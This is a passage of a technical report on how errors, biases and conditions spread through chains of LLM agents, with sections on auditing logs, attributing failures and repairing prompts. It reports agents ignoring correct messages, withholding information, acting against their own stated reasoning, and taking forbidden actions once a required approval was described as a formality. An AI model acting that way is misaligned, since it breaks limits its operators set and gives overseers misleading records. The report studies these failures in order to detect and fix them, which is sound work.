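| Handoffs | Starting at 10% wrong | Starting at 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 35.0% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 28.4% |
| 5 | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 21.1% |

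The same agents can therefore raise the error rate when the first sender is accurate and lower it when the first sender is inaccurate. In a long chain, the first sender's accuracy has little effect on the final error rate, which depends on the ratio of *i* to *c*. Either doubling *c* or halving *i* would lower that rate to 11%.

In Gong and colleagues' HotpotQA results for unedited drafts, *i* was 0.04 and *c* was 0.37 for one handoff. If those rates held at every handoff in a chain, the error rate would settle near 10%.

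They probably wouldn't hold, because agents correct the easy errors first. Suppose that receivers have a 0.4 chance of correcting each error in one half at every handoff, and can never correct the other half. The average *c* is 0.2 at the first handoff but falls afterwards. If 10% of facts are wrong at the start and no new errors appear, 5.4% would still be wrong after five handoffs, whereas a constant *c* of 0.2 predicts 3.3%.

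The model also treats each fact separately, so it can't represent a wrong figure that makes three later calculations wrong, or a fact that an agent drops. It assumes that agents err independently, although copies of one AI model share a prior. And it keeps both rates the same at every handoff, even if the first receiver can read the source documents and the last one can't.

### Planted errors in financial reports

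In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents in which the rates should change from stage to stage. A research agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for internal consistency. Only the research agent sees the filings. Across 140 questions, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the research agent's output, usually by 15% to 40%.

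In one illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the paragraph because it is internally consistent.

Two detectors then checked each agent's output for the errors. One was GPT-4o, which flagged anything suspicious without access to the filings, and the other was a program that compared the numbers with reference values.

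| Output checked | GPT-4o | Program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection drops most when raw figures turn into calculations. Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to catch at each stage, which is plausible, since a reader has to work backwards from "8.3%" to find the wrong cost. But the percentages cover all 346 errors at every stage, so a wrong figure that the writer left out of the report counts as undetected. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash in every role, only 65.9% of the wrong figures remained after the writer had finished. Omitted errors therefore probably account for some of the drop in detection.

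That later experiment compared three arrangements. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. With a check after the last agent, 58.4% remained. With the same check after every handoff, and corrections passed on to the next agent, 16.2% remained.

The comparison is weaker evidence against final checks than it seems, because the final check could flag errors but not correct them. It therefore couldn't have lowered error survival, and the 2.3-point difference is probably due to chance. The comparison does show that a warning is useless when no agent remains to act on it. A final check that could edit the report might do much better, since the program in the first experiment still found two-thirds of the errors in the reviewer's output.

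As with critiques, agents did not always act fully on the checks between them. The checks caught 266 errors, but in 87 of those cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one.

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for longer chains, which multiplies the chances of an error escaping each check. The three checks flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the paper gives the chances of escaping them as 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors survive, but the measured figure was 16.2%.

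Multiplying the rates has two problems. First, the reported confidence intervals imply that each rate is a share of all 346 errors, but only about a quarter of the errors were still present when the third check ran. It flagged roughly 43% of those, so it was much more effective than the 89.3% figure suggests. Second, multiplying assumes that each check catches a fresh share of the errors the earlier ones missed. All three checks together flagged 76.9%, hardly more than the first alone, so an error that got past the first check usually got past the others too. The two-rate model doesn't account for the fact that some errors are harder to catch than others.

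### A chain in which errors declined

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report what looks like the opposite result. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into separate claims and scored every claim from 0 to 1, using its similarity to a set of reference facts and a language model's judgement. The average over an answer's claims is its hallucination score, and

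amplification factor = last agent's score ÷ first agent's score

A factor below 1 means the chain reduced hallucination. In three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64. In two-agent chains, the factor was 0.84.

Factual accuracy also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 78.9% to 76.9%. The two results are compatible because the scoring treats a claim with no close match among the reference facts as fully hallucinated, even if it is true. An agent can therefore improve its score by deleting details. The researchers followed claims from one agent to the next and classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 11.4% as deleted, and 3.8% as correct claims that the next agent had spoiled or needlessly removed.

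The order of the models also accounts for some of the improvement. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for the first position, and Llama 3 70B's matches the average for the third, so each model seems to have kept the same place throughout the main experiment. The score may have fallen partly because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims in any position. In a smaller experiment that changed the order, GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last. With the model held constant, the chain therefore reduced hallucination by about a fifth rather than a third.

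Jamshidi and colleagues describe their chains with an equation of the same form as the two-rate model, in which the score settles at a fixed level. They don't report estimates of the equation's coefficients, so a developer can't use the experiment to predict where the score would settle in a longer chain.

Most of the disagreement with Singh and Pawar comes from differences in what the later agents could see. In the general-knowledge chains, every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and could check claims about DNA against its own training. The financial writer and reviewer had only the previous agent's text, and no model is likely to have memorized one company's costs for one year. In the two-rate model, *c* was therefore high for the general-knowledge chains and low for the financial chain. Even so, about 40% of the planted financial errors disappeared without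 any checks, so neither set-up supports the idea that errors always grow as agents pass them on.

### Predicting a system's response from its agents

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring each agent separately and combining the results to estimate how far an error will spread before a developer runs the whole system on every possible fault.

They run a question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. A language model acting as observer then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, on four scales: factual error, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance. From about 100 questions, they fit two sets of weights for each agent:

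change in input = *A* × changes arriving from the planted error and from earlier agents

change in output = *M* × change in input

*A* and *M* are matrices because there are four kinds of error, and an agent can turn one kind into another. To predict how a new error will affect the final answer, the method measures the change only where the error enters, then applies the weights agent by agent in workflow order.

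With a single kind of error, the fraction of a change that reaches the reply is found by multiplying the fractions passed on along each route and adding the results. If a planner passes on 0.8 of a change and a writer passes on 0.5 of what it receives, 0.4 of the original change reaches the reply. If the planner's output also goes through a critic that passes on 0.5 to the writer, the second route adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, for a total of 0.6.

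Yu and colleagues tested this with three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow, including chains, debates and votes. The predictions put the test conditions in nearly the right order of severity, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. A simpler method that related the initial change directly to the final one, ignoring the steps between, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.58. The method was only slightly better than the simpler one at predicting the size of the response, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, its rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. A developer could reasonably use such predictions to decide which workflow to protect first, but not to forecast how many answers will be wrong.

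Both runs include the mistakes agents make on their own, so those mistakes largely cancel out. The method estimates how much of an existing error gets through, which corresponds to 1 − *c*, but it estimates nothing that corresponds to *i*. It also counts any difference between the runs as a change, even when the difference results from an agent noticing the error. The researchers checked their observer against two stronger models, but they used a different scoring procedure from the one used for the predictions.

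A factual error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. Agents with correct evidence can compensate for an error in another agent's input, but no agent has correct evidence when the error is in the input they all share.

### How a biased judgement fades

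*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* tracked messages containing judgements rather than facts through three-agent chains built from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from −1 to +1, the agents rated their support for removing each official in 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns. Every agent read the same encyclopedia pages and official posts. The first agent also read ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of recall, and then passed on its rating, its confidence and a short reason.

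The first agent's rating shifted towards recall by 0.171 compared with identical chains without the comments. The second agent's shifted by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so more than half of the effect was gone after two handoffs. When all three agents could read the comments, the later agents' ratings shifted by 0.032 more.

The effect seems to have faded because receivers moved back towards their own reading of the evidence, not because the message lost information on the way. They moved further when they disagreed more with the sender. The average correction was 0.128 when the sender's rating was one step on the seven-point scale from the one the receiver would have given alone, and 0.222 when it was three or more steps away. The effect also faded in chains of three identical models, so the fading didn't depend on having different models check one another.

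The prompt encouraged this behaviour, however, by presenting each message as a previous commentator's view, "for reference only", and instructing the receiver to form its own judgement. Agents told to build on earlier work might preserve much more of the bias. The bias also fell by less at the second handoff (26%) than at the first (39%), so extra agents wouldn't necessarily remove the rest.

### Which part of the message carried the bias

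The same study then varied what each agent passed on. It measured drift, the distance between a receiver's rating and the one it gave from the evidence alone, averaged over the second and third agents. (This baseline differs from the one behind the shifts above, so the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable.)

| What the sender passed on | Downstream drift |
|---|---|
| Rating, confidence and reason | 0.097 |
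| Rating and confidence only | 0.021 |
| Reason only | 0.067 |

The structured fields had little influence without the free text. A rating alone gives a receiver no argument to consider, and it is easy to set aside when the receiver has its own evidence. But a written reason can also state the sender's conclusion, so the experiment can't show whether the argument, the tone or the restated conclusion influenced the receivers. Tone may have contributed, since only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, yet the reasons were more negative than those of agents that hadn't seen the comments.

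Dropping the free text would protect a chain from a misled sender, but receivers would presumably be just as likely to discount a sender whose judgement was sound. The study measured influence rather than accuracy because a recall case has no agreed right answer.

This finding doesn't apply to a field such as `refund_window_days`. The recall agents could disregard a rating because they all had the evidence behind it, but a receiver without the policy page could replace the 14 only with a guess from its prior. For facts like this, the main question is whether the message still contains them after several agents have rewritten it.

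### Prose, JSON and the strength of the relay

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) tested five message formats by passing briefs along chains of six agents. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as a ticket's owner, a deadline or a forbidden action. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to restate the whole brief in a set format. The formats were free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON with six fixed keys, three-part statements (subject, relation, object), and flat lists of keys and values.

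With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay, format hardly mattered. After six handoffs, a grader could recover at least 97.3% of the facts from every format. Most of the missing facts were lost at the first step, when the model converted the brief, rather than in later copying. Prose with the exact-copy instruction kept all the facts and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON. Also asking each agent to analyse the brief made the messages longer but changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

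With a much weaker relay, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the formats diverged. The table gives the share of facts whose exact wording survived.

| Format | After one handoff | After six | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with exact-copy instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON with fixed keys | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Three-part statements | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
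| Keys and values | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

The small model struggled to turn prose into JSON and lost many facts in doing so, but the facts that made it into the JSON lasted well over later handoffs. On Zeng's main measure, in which the grader answers questions from the message, JSON rose from fourth place after one handoff to second after six. Structure alone can't explain this, because the other two structured formats lost facts about as fast as prose did. Two possible reasons are that fixed keys give every fact a set place and that small models have seen a great deal of JSON in training.

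The comparison covers only two relays, which differ in family and in how they run as well as in size, so we can't tell from it how strong a model must be before format stops mattering. A developer whose pipeline mixes models should choose a format that suits the weakest one. For up to six handoffs, prose with a strict copying instruction was at least as good as JSON, even with the weak relay.

### What the sender leaves out

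Zeng's agents were told to pass on everything. Many real agents condense what they pass on, and then the content of the message can matter more than its format. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on mathematics problems with 21 open-weight models. They ran each pipeline twice, once with every stage seeing only the previous message and once with the original problem added, and took the difference in accuracy. The worst case was a four-stage pipeline using Gemma 3 12B, which solved 15.0% of the problems from the messages alone and 55.5% when each stage could also see the problem. The same model solved 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline.

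A three-stage version separated the effects of form and content. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Gemma 3 12B lost under each of four instructions to the agent that summarised the problem.

| What the agent had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus every stated relationship between them | 4.5 | 7.0 |

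If a problem states that Ann has three more apples than Ben, who has five, a list of quantities may include the 3 and the 5 but omit "more than". Lists make this omission more likely, but adding one phrase to the instruction prevented most of the resulting loss and reduced it for all nine models tested on these problems. Using prose instead of a list helped seven of them, but made little difference on a second set of problems. These results come from mathematics, where a missing relationship usually leads to a wrong answer, so the losses in other work may be smaller.

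Later agents can't reconstruct what a summary has dropped unless they can see the source. In another pipeline, which had the lossy summary in the middle, Gemma 3 12B recovered 23.5 points when the stage after the summary was shown the original problem. Showing the problem to the stage before the summary lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Newer models had the same trouble. Gemma 4 12B, for example, lost 37.0 points in the four-stage pipeline.

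### What a schema preserves and what it can't correct

A message can also keep a condition but no longer present it as mandatory. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who finds that a document lacks the security approval required before it may be sent. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete later, and the next agent mentions that it is missing but still asks to send the document.

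When a model condensed such findings through several simulated handoffs, 97.2% of the resulting messages no longer presented the condition as binding, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the condensed messages kept the original fields, the figures were 27.8% and zero. The difference in how many messages kept the condition binding is partly a matter of definition, because a missing field can itself count as a failure to do so. The difference in forbidden actions doesn't have that problem. A single model call wrote all the simulated stages, so conditions might weaken more slowly or more quickly in a chain of separate agents.

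Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged messages and restored four fields: a stop label, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. It stayed at zero when any one of the last three fields was missing, but rose to 7.0% without the stop label. The label worked because the developer had already defined its effect in the executor's instructions, which made explicit blocks binding and caveats optional. A field such as `promise_refund` needs the same kind of definition, or an agent several steps later may read it as a preference.

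A schema preserves wrong values about as well as correct ones. Zeng replaced the owner's name in briefs with a wrong one after the third handoff and let the weak relay continue. Three handoffs later, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and in 97% of the JSON chains. The true name lasted about as well in the unaltered chains. Changing the name did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts in any format, although the experiment couldn't rule out a loss of up to 13 points for free prose.

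No agent could have corrected that name, because nothing else in the brief identified the real owner. The experiment therefore doesn't show how agents treat an error that contradicts another field, such as a 14-day window next to a last return date 41 days away. A schema could help with such contradictions, since a program can compare two fields more easily than two sentences. Protecting the record in transit doesn't fix errors made before it was written. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that cryptographically signed records still contained the mistakes an agent had made when it first extracted the user's requirements.

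## What logs can and cannot show

An auditor can't always rerun a pipeline with an edited message. The provider may have withdrawn the model, or the agents may have read web pages that have since changed. Many auditors therefore have only the records of finished runs, and what they can find out depends on what the developer stored.

### What to log for each handoff

For each handoff, the log needs:

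- the exact assembled input, meaning all the text the program sent to the receiver's model, in order and with the role of each part;
- the message as the sender wrote it, with a version number;
- the receiver's complete output;
- the receiver's actions, including the arguments, result and status of each tool call;
- the receiver's configuration, including its model version, settings and tools.

The version number matters because senders revise messages. If the policy agent corrects a record from 30 days to 14 while the writer is drafting, the writer's reply of "30 days" may correctly follow the earlier version.

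Developers can collect most of this without changing their agents. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a small program between the agents and the model to copy every request and response.

Many logs contain only the agents' outputs. Suppose that such a log has the policy agent's record, with a window of 14 days, and the writer's reply, with 30. At least three faults would produce the same log:

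- **Lost:** the program cut the record out of an overlong input, so the writer never saw it.
- **Ignored:** the writer saw the record but went by its prior.
- **Misread:** the record also listed 30 days for exchanges, and the writer used that figure.

The assembled input shows whether the record reached the writer, but it doesn't separate the second fault from the third. To separate them, the auditor can change the exchange period in the record to 45 and run the writer again. If the reply changes to 45, the writer is using the wrong field. If the reply still gives 30, the number probably comes from the writer's prior.

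Chen and colleagues measured how much the missing inputs matter by giving a language model the traces of 220 failed runs, along with the correct answers to the tasks, and asking which step had caused each failure. The model identified the right step in 30% of cases with full traces, in 19% without the agents' inputs, and in 17% without the inputs or the description of the system and its configuration. The researchers also examined Who&When, an earlier benchmark of 184 failed runs that stores only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the runs.

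### Counting ignored and withheld messages

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted the failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. Ignoring another agent's input accounted for 1.90%, and withholding important information for 0.85%. Repeating steps was the most common type, at 15.7%, followed by a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, at 13.2%.

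The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of runs. They don't measure how often an agent ignores a message, because nobody counted the messages that agents followed.

The labels are also less certain than the paper's headline agreement (kappa) of 0.88 suggests. Three experts reached that figure by labelling 15 traces in rounds of five, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. OpenAI's o1 then labelled the full set. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked. Ignored input is rare, so a few labelling mistakes could change its share considerably.

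Rare types of failure are also hard to tell apart. Cemri and colleagues note that information can go missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the system lost part of the conversation. In one trace, an agent that handled a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username needed. The supervisor didn't ask, and it kept failing to log in. Those repeated failures make the cause visible in the trace. An agent that ignores a message and writes a plausible answer leaves much less evidence, so the 1.90% figure for ignored messages is probably an underestimate.

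All the models in these traces are old by December 2026 standards: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama 7B. The frameworks may not be typical either. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the taxonomy comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of its types, including repeated steps, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

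### Assigning blame to an agent and a step

Other researchers try to identify the single error behind each failure. Who&When defines this decisive error as the earliest one whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. A method gets one score for naming the responsible agent and another for naming the exact step.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) put this question directly to five recent closed models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate method, EMFA, around the older GPT-4o in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA starts from the step where the failure became visible, traces the information used there back through earlier steps, and marks where errors entered, spread or disappeared. It also searches separately for loops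 in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It then selects up to four possible causes and assesses whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The short runs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29. The first three rows come from Liao and colleagues and the rest from Zheng and colleagues.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
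|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

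The newer models do far better than GPT-4o did when it read the whole log at once, but they still miss the right step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. Differences between the newer models mean little because their percentages are based on 63 short runs and only 28 long ones. On the long runs, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by a single run.

Identifying the agent that caused a failure is much easier than identifying the step where it went wrong, but less useful. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of long runs but the right step in 6.9%. An auditor who relied on these answers would often change the right agent's prompt for the wrong reason. Near misses can still help by narrowing down which part of the log to read. In *DeFA* (2026), a method that read the log step by step named the exact step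 in 22% to 27% of runs and came within three steps in about 60%. Coming within three steps is less informative in short runs, since a guess at the middle of a nine-step run is that close to seven of the nine steps.

A method for attributing failures can also score well because of where the labels fall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that in a set of customer-service runs, a rule that always blames the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these failures had no decisive error, because the agent gave up and the labellers marked the point where it stopped. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance. The paper therefore recommends subtracting the score of the best fixed-position rule from any method's accuracy.

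Which agent is to blame also depends on how researchers define blame. Suppose the policy agent sends 41 instead of 14, and the writer copies the number even though it was told to check the policy page. Under the Who&When definition, the policy agent is to blame because it made the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would blame the writer, because they assign responsibility to the step where an agent responsible for checking failed to catch the mistake. A developer could reasonably fix either agent.

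*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) proposes the most relevant method for auditing handoffs. A model first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on. It then examines the most likely handoffs and assigns each handoff one of nine labels. Three labels raise no concern: the receiver used the source faithfully, did not use it, or left too little evidence to judge. Four mark a possible new error: the receiver misread the source, adopted it without checking, applied information that didn't fit, or made a correction that was itself wrong. The other two mark an inherited error and a successful repair.

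In one run, a program correctly found that, of all US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are the farthest apart. The next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that became the final answer. A map of which agent read which output would connect the two steps but wouldn't show which one introduced the error.

Across 1,228 failed runs, *BLADE* identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than the same model did when it read the whole log at once. Information about which steps depended on which had mixed effects alone. Adding the labels improved accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested them separately. The label "did not use it" is a problem for this report's question because it counts as harmless, even though an agent that fails to use a correct record has made the error an auditor is looking for.

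Many of those runs came from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators planted one error in each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know the cause of each failure. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because methods already identify nearly all the errors in them.

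### Estimating risk from the message and the response

An auditor with thousands of finished runs may not know which ones failed. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that each agent's answer is wrong, based on what the agent received and how it responded.

Their method begins with a local score *b*, based on signs of the receiver's own uncertainty, such as the probabilities it assigned to its words. For each handoff, it converts the task, both agents' roles, the sender's message and the receiver's output into a list of numbers. From these, a small trained network produces two adjustments. One, δ_right, applies if the sender was right, and the other, δ_wrong, applies if the sender was wrong. Since nobody knows which is the case, the method weights them by *r*, the sender's own estimated risk:

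receiver's risk = σ(*b* + Σ [(1 − *r*) × δ_right + *r* × δ_wrong])

The sum covers all the senders, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In an invented example, *b* = −1, which alone gives a risk of 27%. The writer has repeated the figure in the record, which lowers its risk if the policy agent was right (δ_right = −0.5) and raises it if the policy agent was wrong (δ_wrong = 2). If the policy agent's own risk of being wrong is *r* = 0.3, the writer's risk is 32%. With *r* = 0.8, it is 62%, although the text of the reply is the same. A negative δ_wrong would mean that the receiver seems to have corrected the sender's error.

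To find out what the messages add, the researchers compared this method with one that read the receiver's task, role and output but not the messages it had received. They scored both methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5. On mathematics and medical questions, the method with messages did better in 46 of 54 comparisons, by about 0.05 on average. In plain chains, where each agent sees only the previous one's output, the average gain was about 0.02.

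Messages therefore contain some information about errors that the receiver's text lacks, but the scores, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.74 in the chains depending on the task and model, are too weak to decide whether any single answer is right. The agents ran on very small Qwen3 models, with at most 4 billion parameters. The method also needs past runs with known answers to learn from, and its adjustments are correlations, so they don't show whether the receiver relied on the message.

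### Checking a message against the sender's own work

A sender's log can show whether its message is accurate, even before a receiver reads it. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a checker model an agent's final reply and its work record, which included every tool call and result. The checker listed errors, which were statements that the record contradicted or did not contain, and omissions, which were important results that the reply left out. Replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.73 errors and 0.68 omissions each. With an added message specifying what the reply had to contain, the averages fell to 0.53 errors and 0.54 omissions.

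For the refund record, the auditor would give the checker the policy agent's lookup and ask it to quote the passage behind each field. If the lookup returned 14 and the record has 41, the policy agent made the error. If the lookup also excluded sale items and the record doesn't mention this, the omission could mislead even a writer that follows the record exactly. If the policy page itself was out of date, the record would still pass, because the check compares it only with the lookup. The checker can also make mistakes, so a person should read the passages it quotes.

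An accurate message can still be useless to its reader. Jiang and colleagues judged 54% of 480 replies unusable, most often because they pointed to material the reader had never seen or used labels the agent had invented while working. One reply cited findings as "R07" and "R09", entries in an index that only the agent had searched. The rate was 70% when the agent had used tools in three or more turns before replying. The readers in this study stood in for people, but a receiving agent with a separate context would have the same difficulty with "R07". If that agent relied on its prior instead, a log that omitted its assembled input would make it look as if it had ignored a clear message.

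### Reasoning, decision and action

Logs often include the receiver's written reasoning, which auditors may want to compare with what the receiver did. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied models playing poker in a simulator and split that comparison into whether a model's stated decision follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches that decision.

When the models had to write their decision on a labelled line, their actions nearly always matched it, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead extracted the decision from free text, the rate appeared to be 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini, but the program often picked the wrong phrase from sentences such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger". This is a reason to be cautious about the 13.2% that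 Cemri and colleagues report for mismatches between reasoning and action, since a model labelled those mismatches by reading traces.

Reasoning that didn't support the decision was more common, at least for Haiku. In a separate test, the models had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the break-even chance for a call, the rule and their decision. The rule was to fold if the estimate was below the break-even chance, raise if it was more than 0.05 above it, and otherwise call. In one case, Haiku wrote an estimate of 0.42 and a break-even chance of 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku instead decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength", and then called. A check that compared only the decision with the action would have missed this error.

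Errors of this kind made up 11.3% of Haiku's decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. All but one of Haiku's 218 such errors were too cautious, which suggests a habit rather than random arithmetic slips. In a further run, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut its rate of these errors from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek's wrong decisions came mostly from poor estimates or close calls, though it completed the labelled lines in only 62% of its responses.

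The same idea can make a handoff's log easier to read. The developer could have the writer fill in two fields before it drafts each email:

```json
{
  "period_in_record": 14,
  "period_for_reply": 30
}
```

Here the writer read the record correctly and then overrode it. A 30 in the first field would mean the writer misread the record or never received it. If both fields contained 14 and the email still promised 30 days, the fault would be in the drafting. But the extra fields may change the behaviour they are meant to record, because writing "14" just before the email could make the writer more likely to repeat it. The developer should therefore either keep the fields in the live pipeline or also test the writer without them.

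### Choosing handoffs for an edit test

Even a complete log can't establish what influenced a receiver, because the influence may not appear in anything the receiver writes. In the chains that rated Taiwanese officials, the comments changed the first agents' ratings, but only 4.9% of the reasons those agents gave repeated a claim from the comments. Visible reasoning can also mislead, as when DeepSeek and Kimi cited the right evidence and then gave the sender's wrong answer.

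An auditor can use a log to decide where to run edit tests. Good candidates are handoffs in which the output contradicts a field, the checker found a fault in the message, or the estimated risk is high. *DoVer* (2025) automates a similar process. It uses the log to form a hypothesis about which step caused a failure, edits the relevant message between agents, and reruns the system to see whether the result improves. A compliance audit would instead compare the new output with the one the edit implies.

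Rerunning a system takes more effort than reading its logs and doesn't settle every case. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the systems, it identified the right step in 33.3% of failures, compared with 30.3% without reruns. When the method didn't have the correct answers to the tasks, rerunning raised the rate only from 26.1% to 27.6%.

The auditor should also test a random sample of handoffs that look fine, because the logs won't flag a writer that ignores a record but happens to agree with it. Suppose the logs flag 50 of 1,000 handoffs, and the auditor edits the record in 100 of the other 950 and finds that the writer ignores the change in 5. That suggests the writer ignores the record in about 48 of the 950 unflagged handoffs, nearly as many as the logs flagged. With a sample of 100, the true number could be from about 20 to 106.

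## Repairs that have been tested

When an audit shows that a receiving agent ignores its messages, most developers will start by rewriting the agent's instructions, since that takes minutes and adds almost nothing to the running cost. Researchers have tried several versions of this repair, with mostly disappointing results.

### Stronger instructions

Somov and colleagues also tried two stronger prompts with two of the models in their edit test on checklists and other structures. The first prompt warned that someone might have altered the structure and told the model to follow the structure over the original task wherever the two conflicted. The second called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". The table shows the share of cases in which the model's decision matched the structure both before and after the edit.

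| Task | Qwen 3 8B: standard | Warning | "Ultimate truth" | Llama 3.1 8B: standard | Warning | "Ultimate truth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 52% | 62% | 63% | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Fact-checking | 31% | 31% | 21% | 26% | 28% | 35% |
| Table queries | 19% | 18% | 19% | 17% | 9% | 9% |
| Code traces | 30% | 30% | 30% | 22% | 25% | 25% |

The strongest wording raised Qwen's score by 11 points on grading but lowered it by 10 on fact-checking, where its accuracy also fell from 63% to 39%. Llama's score fell on grading and rose on fact-checking. A developer who tested this wording on one model and one task would have learned little about its effect on other models or tasks.

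The strongest wording improved Qwen's grading mainly by making it apply its own checklist more consistently, which is useful but isn't the problem the prompt was meant to solve. Its grades matched its own unedited checklists in 74% of cases, up from 63%. Among those cases, the share in which Qwen also followed the edit rose only from about 83% to 85%.

Making the receiver acknowledge a message did more harm. In their mathematics pipeline, Yang and colleagues required the solver to open with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ..." before its next answer. Uptake of correct warnings fell from 33.6% to 17.5% (an appendix to the paper gives 20.0%), and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, or about 113 of 4,181 problems. Accuracy fell most on problems at level 8 of 10, from 83.5% to 78.0%.

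The likely reason is that the solver could satisfy the new instruction by writing the sentence and then repeating its old answer. The solvers in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* similarly said they understood their feedback and then failed to use it. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this prompt. Requiring something harder to fake, such as recalculating the disputed step, might work better.

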